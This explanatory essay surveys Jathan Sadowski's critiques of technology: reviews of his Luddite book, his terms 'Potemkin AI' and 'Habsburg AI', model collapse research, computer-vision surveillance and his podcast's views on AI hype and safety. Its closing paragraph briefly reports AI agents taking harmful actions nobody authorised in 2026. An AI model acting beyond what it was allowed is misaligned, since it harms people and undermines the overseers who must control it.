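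Discourse Magazine has made a related complaint that modern neo-Luddites, such as the journalist Brian Merchant, rely too heavily on a "usable past". This applies less to Sadowski than to some, because his case against a warehouse scanner doesn't depend on his being right about the Luddites of 1812.

### What reviewers made of the second book

The book reached readers well beyond Sadowski's field. Kadiri (2025) reviewed it for the journal *Surveillance & Society*, and the Left Book Club issued an edition in April 2026. Reviewers generally praised it as an introduction. Forelle thought individual chapters would work well in teaching, and Zorman liked the witty names Sadowski gives to complicated ideas. Zorman also found Sadowski's treatment sometimes superficial, but attributed this to how much the book covers and noted that he admits it.

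Forelle had more serious objections. Some of the sarcastic asides seemed to be Sadowski "letting off steam". He generalises broadly about technologies that cross borders and rarely examines how they work in a particular place. This is surprising, because he had warned, with Bendor, that cities often depart from the corporate plan. Forelle also wanted him to draw more on feminist and decolonial research on technology and on disability studies. Sadowski notices that white men run most of the industry, but these fields could have helped him explain how racism and sexism sustain it.

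The reviewers disagreed most about the ending. In "Futures", Sadowski argues that companies sell their own vision of the future until no other seems possible, and he urges readers to choose a different one. Forelle welcomed the optimism and only wished he had spread it through the book. Lacey (2025), reviewing *The Mechanic and the Luddite* for the British socialist magazine *Red Pepper*, thought the chapters on labour and landlords stood out, but found the conclusion vague. The mechanic and the Luddite appear only at the opening and the end, where Sadowski says he has no solutions and makes a few allusions to "smashing". She feared that "an individualised and abstract politics of refusal" would not be strong enough to change anything.

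Her criticism is fair to this book, especially since the publisher promises "practical tools". It is less fair to Sadowski's work as a whole, because by 2021 he had proposed collective measures, including antitrust, public data repositories and worker involvement in design. He has not explained who would force governments to adopt them, whereas the Luddites had an organisation.

### Must a machine built for profit serve capital?

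Both books depend on the inference that technology built for profit will mostly serve its owners, and Lacey and Forelle both accept it. The most serious challenge to it comes from other socialists. The Australian magazine Overland describes the long dispute over the "machinery question", which is whether workers should resist automation or embrace it because it might free them under the right conditions. People who hope for "fully automated luxury communism" want to embrace it. They expect that once everyone owns the machines capitalists built, those machines will end drudgery.

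Marx gives them some support. In *Capital* he wrote that it took workers time to learn to attack the way capitalists used machinery rather than the machinery itself. Sadowski's history of the Luddites also supports them. If the Luddites could smash one loom and spare another in the same room, the problem was the owner, and someone else might have put the loom to good use.

Sadowski's answer, as far as he gives one, is that design matters as well as ownership. He follows the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that people build their priorities into the things they make. A scanner designed to time every movement would still do so in a publicly owned warehouse, and a new owner would have to redesign it or throw it away. By contrast, a city could immediately put Uber's travel records to good use. This is why Sadowski wants to unmake some technologies and take over others. In the 2021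 essay he wrote that no technology is "sacred in itself" and that each is worthwhile only insofar as it benefits society.

That answer makes the profit motive a reason for suspicion, and people still have to examine each technology separately. This position is easier to defend than the one his broadest statements suggest, but it makes the word "mostly" hard to justify. A fitness tracker can help both its wearer and its maker, and someone would have to measure both benefits to know who gains more. Sadowski's evidence in *Too Smart* is mainly a series of striking cases, and Battista reports that he acknowledges they are extreme. They show that companies can use smart technology against the people who depend on it, but not how often they do.

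## What has he said about AI, its hype and its dangers?

Sadowski's main outlet for his views on AI is *This Machine Kills*, a weekly podcast about technology and political economy. He hosts it with the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr., and Jereme Brown produces it. They describe it as "agitprop against innovation and capital". By June 2026 they had reached episode 460. They usually alternate between a long free episode and one for paying subscribers. Their guests have included mental health workers fighting the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente over its use of AI, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks AI can also strengthen democracy.

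The notes published with each episode are unsigned and summarise a conversation between the two hosts, so they are good evidence of the views Sadowski and Ongweso share but weaker evidence of what Sadowski alone thinks. His essays and interviews are more reliable for his own views, and are the best guide to the two names he has coined for AI, "Potemkin AI" and "Habsburg AI".

### Potemkin AI

Sadowski introduced the term "Potemkin AI" in a Real Life essay of the same name. The essay almost certainly dates from 2018, since he mentions that Facebook had closed its assistant M "this year". Potemkin AI is a service that a company sells as automated although people do much of the work. The term refers to Potemkin, the Russian minister said to have built fake villages to impress Catherine the Great.

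Sadowski thought many technology companies were passing off human work as automation, as the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen had done with the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine he unveiled in 1770. The machine was a carved figure seated at a cabinet. Before each match Kempelen opened the cabinet to show the audience its gears, but a chess master was hiding behind them and worked the figure with magnets and levers. Critics accused SpinVox, which turned voicemails into text, of using human typists. Some apps that offered automatic travel plans or price comparisons had people reading their customers' private emails. Facebook's assistant M also relied on people.

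He distinguishes this from a "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Software that helps judges decide sentences is a black box if its maker keeps the formula secret, but the formula exists. Kempelen showed people the inside of his machine and lied about what they were seeing. A regulator that forced companies to publish their code would therefore help with the sentencing software, but the code would reveal little about a transcription service if people in a call centre do the work.

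Sadowski gives two motives for the deception, profit and power. His example of profit is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small tasks, such as labelling pictures. One study put the median wage there at about $2 an hour. SpinVox would have fitted his definition better because, as he admits, Amazon is open about using people and even named the site after the hoax. He relies on the scholar Lilly Irani's argument that the site is designed so that programmers can command workers as if they were part of the software. Her argument is a good criticism of how employers treat these workers, but it isn't evidence that anyone was fooled.

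His example of power is stronger. In China, cameras at some crossings could pick out jaywalkers, show their details on a screen and text them a fine. But he quotes a *New York Times* report that teams of people were still sorting through police photos by hand, while the authorities told the public that the high-tech system was already in place. Sadowski compares this to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave because they never know whether a guard is watching. People who believe a machine is analysing every camera feed will behave as though it is.

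He qualifies his criticism, writing that the problem "isn't necessarily with AI, per se, or that AI doesn't work". He blames the hype, and the fact that most of the money goes to people who want profit or control. He also praises researchers who build useful tools without overpromising.

Much of the essay is now out of date. Sadowski wrote that even dull clickwork was too advanced for machines, but models now transcribe voicemails, label pictures and plan trips without hidden workers. He also described fears of another "AI winter", a collapse in funding like that of the 1970s, which has not come. His account of hidden labour has held up better. People still label data and rate models' answers, often for low pay, but most of them now help to train the product, whereas the SpinVox typists allegedly stood in for it.

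Sadowski also called Potemkin AI a "placeholder" that gets people used to an application before the technology is ready. Once facial recognition works well, the police no longer have to pretend it does, and people who have already accepted the cameras are less likely to object.

The original meaning still fits some cases. In February 2026 Sadowski and Ongweso discussed Moltbook, a social network supposedly run by and for AI agents, and dismissed it as "performative puppetry". Reporters had found that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

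### Hype, jobs and GPT-5

The hosts of This Machine Kills went further in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. In an episode called "The Launch of a Stillborn God", they argued, according to the episode notes, that enormous investment was producing merely "normal" or "mid" technology. Many people found the launch disappointing, but the leading models have improved a great deal since then, so the episode was a poor guide to what came next.

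In March 2026 they discussed two studies which found that AI made people's work more intense and gave them more of it. Sadowski's Marxism would lead him to expect this. If a lawyer can draft a contract in half the time, her firm decides whether she goes home early or drafts twice as many. A better model would not change who decides, so their argument about work doesn't depend on whether models improve. Two studies can't establish what is happening across a whole economy, but they are evidence against the assumption that faster tools automatically mean less work.

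They took a similar view of the job cuts at Amazon and Meta in late 2025, saying the companies were cutting wages to help pay for AI infrastructure. The usual explanation is that AI can now do the jobs. If the companies were instead saving money, the jobs might return when spending slows. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two explanations apart, and both could be true of the same company.

In September 2025 the hosts also described three camps of AI boosters in Silicon Valley. One is devoted to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Another wants companies to put existing systems to everyday use, and the third sees AI as a contest between America and China. They pointed out that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had written articles supporting all three.

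### Habsburg AI and model collapse

Sadowski coined the term "Habsburg AI" on the podcast and posted a definition in February 2023, which Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* reproduces. He meant a system trained so heavily on the output of other generative models that it becomes "an inbred mutant, likely with exaggerated, grotesque features". The name refers to the Spanish Habsburgs, who married their cousins and nieces for generations to keep power in the family, and whose line died out in 1700.

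Researchers call the underlying problem model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in a model trained repeatedly on machine-generated data. For example, suppose one in every thousand pictures in a collection shows a kingfisher. A model trained on the collection produces a thousand new pictures, of which one, on average, shows a kingfisher. There is still about a 37% chance that none of them does, and a model trained only on those pictures can't produce kingfishers. After twenty rounds, the chance that kingfishers have disappeared is about nine in ten. Real models also make mistakes, which the next model learns as if they were facts.

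Rare gene variants disappear from a small, closed population in the same way, so the Habsburg comparison is more accurate than most metaphors for AI. It fits the symptoms less well, because Sadowski expected grotesque exaggeration, but the clearest effect is that the models' outputs become more alike.

The best-known experiments came out in the summer of 2024. In *Nature*, British and Canadian researchers described training a model on handwritten numbers, then training each new model on the previous one's output. According to Worldcrunch's *AI Inbreeding*, the numbers were blurred after 20 generations and had merged into a single indistinct shape after 30. A week later, researchers at Rice and Stanford reported that image generators produced more generic and flawed pictures as the share of AI-made training data grew. They compared the process to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers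 fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

That August, Sadowski told the news agency AFP that his term had "aged very well", in a story The Guardian Nigeria ran as *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?* But he said the open question was "how much synthetic data is too much". Anton Lozhkov, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, countered in the same story that nobody trains models on repeated rounds of synthetic data in practice, and said his company sometimes threw away up to 90% of the data it collected from the web.

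Including human data in each round of training makes a large difference. If a tenth of each round's pictures are fresh photographs, kingfishers may vanish from one round but will return in a later one. According to *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data*, a 2024 conference paper, avoiding collapse requires a good enough first model and a large enough share of real data in each later model's training data. Making Science Public repeats an estimate that even 10% can greatly slow collapse or prevent it. The necessary share probably varies with the model and the task, so 10% is a rule of thumb at best.

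Synthetic data can even add variety. A driverless-car company has very little footage of children running into the road, but it can simulate thousands of cases. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) describes the claim that unrealistic synthetic data often produces better models than realistic data does. Developers can also check some kinds of output before they train on it, by running a program or verifying a calculation, and discard what fails, but the handwriting experiment had no such filter.

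Text written by people isn't always good training data either. *Poisoning the AI well*, an article by Heuer for the private bank LGT, describes a study by researchers at the University of Texas and two other American universities. They found that models trained continually on popular but low-quality web text became worse at reasoning and remembering. This suggests that developers need to consider a text's quality as well as who or what wrote it.

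Model collapse occurs in the laboratory, but the general decay many people predicted from it has not happened. Companies have used synthetic data for years, and their best models have kept improving. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told Heuer that collapse was unlikely to go away on its own, but that he was "not worried at all" because today's models would be immensely useful even if they never improved.

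Sadowski was less relaxed when Heuer interviewed him for the same March 2026 article. He said nobody yet knew the tipping point at which synthetic data would cause collapse. Companies might have made advances they were keeping secret, he said, but they also "need to downplay concerns" so that investors don't worry about the boom slowing down. Companies do have that motive, but customers and outside researchers test the models for themselves, and a model that was deteriorating overall would do worse on those tests whatever its maker told investors.

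### Surveillance and ground truth

In June 2025 *Nature* published a two-page commentary by Sadowski, which Monash University lists as *Computer-vision research is hiding its role in creating 'Big Brother' technologies*. Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images and video. Sadowski was writing about a study in the same journal by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, who had first released it in 2023 as a preprint titled *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*.

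The researchers traced the patents that cited papers presented at a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020. They gathered more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* They examined a random sample of 100 papers and patents in detail and searched the full collection automatically for surveillance-related words, according to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*.

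In the sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. The number of papers that led to surveillance-related patents was five times higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s, and most came from the United States and China. The researchers also found that papers often referred to people as "objects", so someone reading about "object tracking" might not realise that it meant tracking shoppers.

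Sadowski agreed with the study's conclusions, writing that it revealed "an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications" by armies, police forces and companies. The study gave him a systematic count, which *Too Smart* lacked, to set beside the striking cases.

The count covers the extraction of data about people, though, which is a much broader category than spying on them. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to detect human bodies, and so does a system that monitors patients for falls. A patent shows only that somebody wanted to own an idea, and companies never use many of the ideas they patent. The word "hiding" in the commentary's title also goes further than the evidence, since "object" is an ordinary technical term that researchers may use without meaning to conceal anything. The term can still keep the public from noticing what the research is for.

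The journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values* accepted another of his articles, "Machine's Eye View: Postmodern Data Science and the Politics of Ground Truth", in April 2025. Ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. If an insurer wants software to spot damaged roofs in aerial photographs, somebody first has to label thousands of roofs as damaged or sound. A cautious assessor and a generous one would label them differently, and the software would learn to reproduce the labels of whichever one the insurer hired. It could score 99% on a test and still be wrong about a homeowner's roof, because the test measures agreement with the assessor.

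The subtitle refers to this political side of ground truth, which is relevant to Sadowski's work on insurance. Synthetic data makes the problem harder. Offenhuber points out that researchers use such data as ground truth even though it imitates observations of the world without referring to anything in it. A homeowner who disputes a photograph of their roof can ask for an inspection, but there is no real object to check synthetic data against.

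### Doomers and AI safety

"Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Sadowski does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks this could happen, or given his view of the research meant to prevent it. The closest evidence is from the podcast and concerns other targets.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns about AI in his 2024 book *Nexus*. The notes to This Machine Kills' *367. A Brief History of Apocalypse* trace his doomsday scenarios to "an extreme form of technological determinism", the belief that technology drives history by itself. The hosts also thought he showed too little interest in political economy. This fits Sadowski's view that people with money and power decide what machines do. The criticism is weaker against AI-safety researchers, many of whom blame the danger on particular companies racing each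 other and want governments to slow them down.

The hosts have also criticized Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. In March 2026 they discussed its dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use its models for weapons and surveillance. They argued that the two sides disagreed about what the technology could currently do, not about the ethics of using AI in war, and warned listeners not to treat Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a hero of resistance. If they are right, the company's objections could disappear as its models become more reliable. They were questioning how far Anthropic's principles go, which leaves open whether the dangers the company warns about are real.

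Other critics of the industry say that talk of extinction is a kind of hype, because a product that could end the world sounds worth investing in. Sadowski doesn't draw that conclusion in his essay on Potemkin AI, though the essay might lead a reader to it.

People who take the risk seriously reply that the worry is older than the companies that might profit from it. According to Arc, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, then decided that such AI threatened humanity. Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism who now calls it dangerous, told FOC Media (2023) that the movement took shape from about 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an article on "existential risk". OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so the companies did not invent the fear, although they could still be using it to sell their products.

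They can also point to 2026, when investigators documented AI agents taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Sadowski has a political reason to take this seriously, since he already expects companies to put profit ahead of caution. But public ownership, his usual remedy, would only partly help. It might remove the pressure to release a model too early, but the new owners would still have to find out how to control it.
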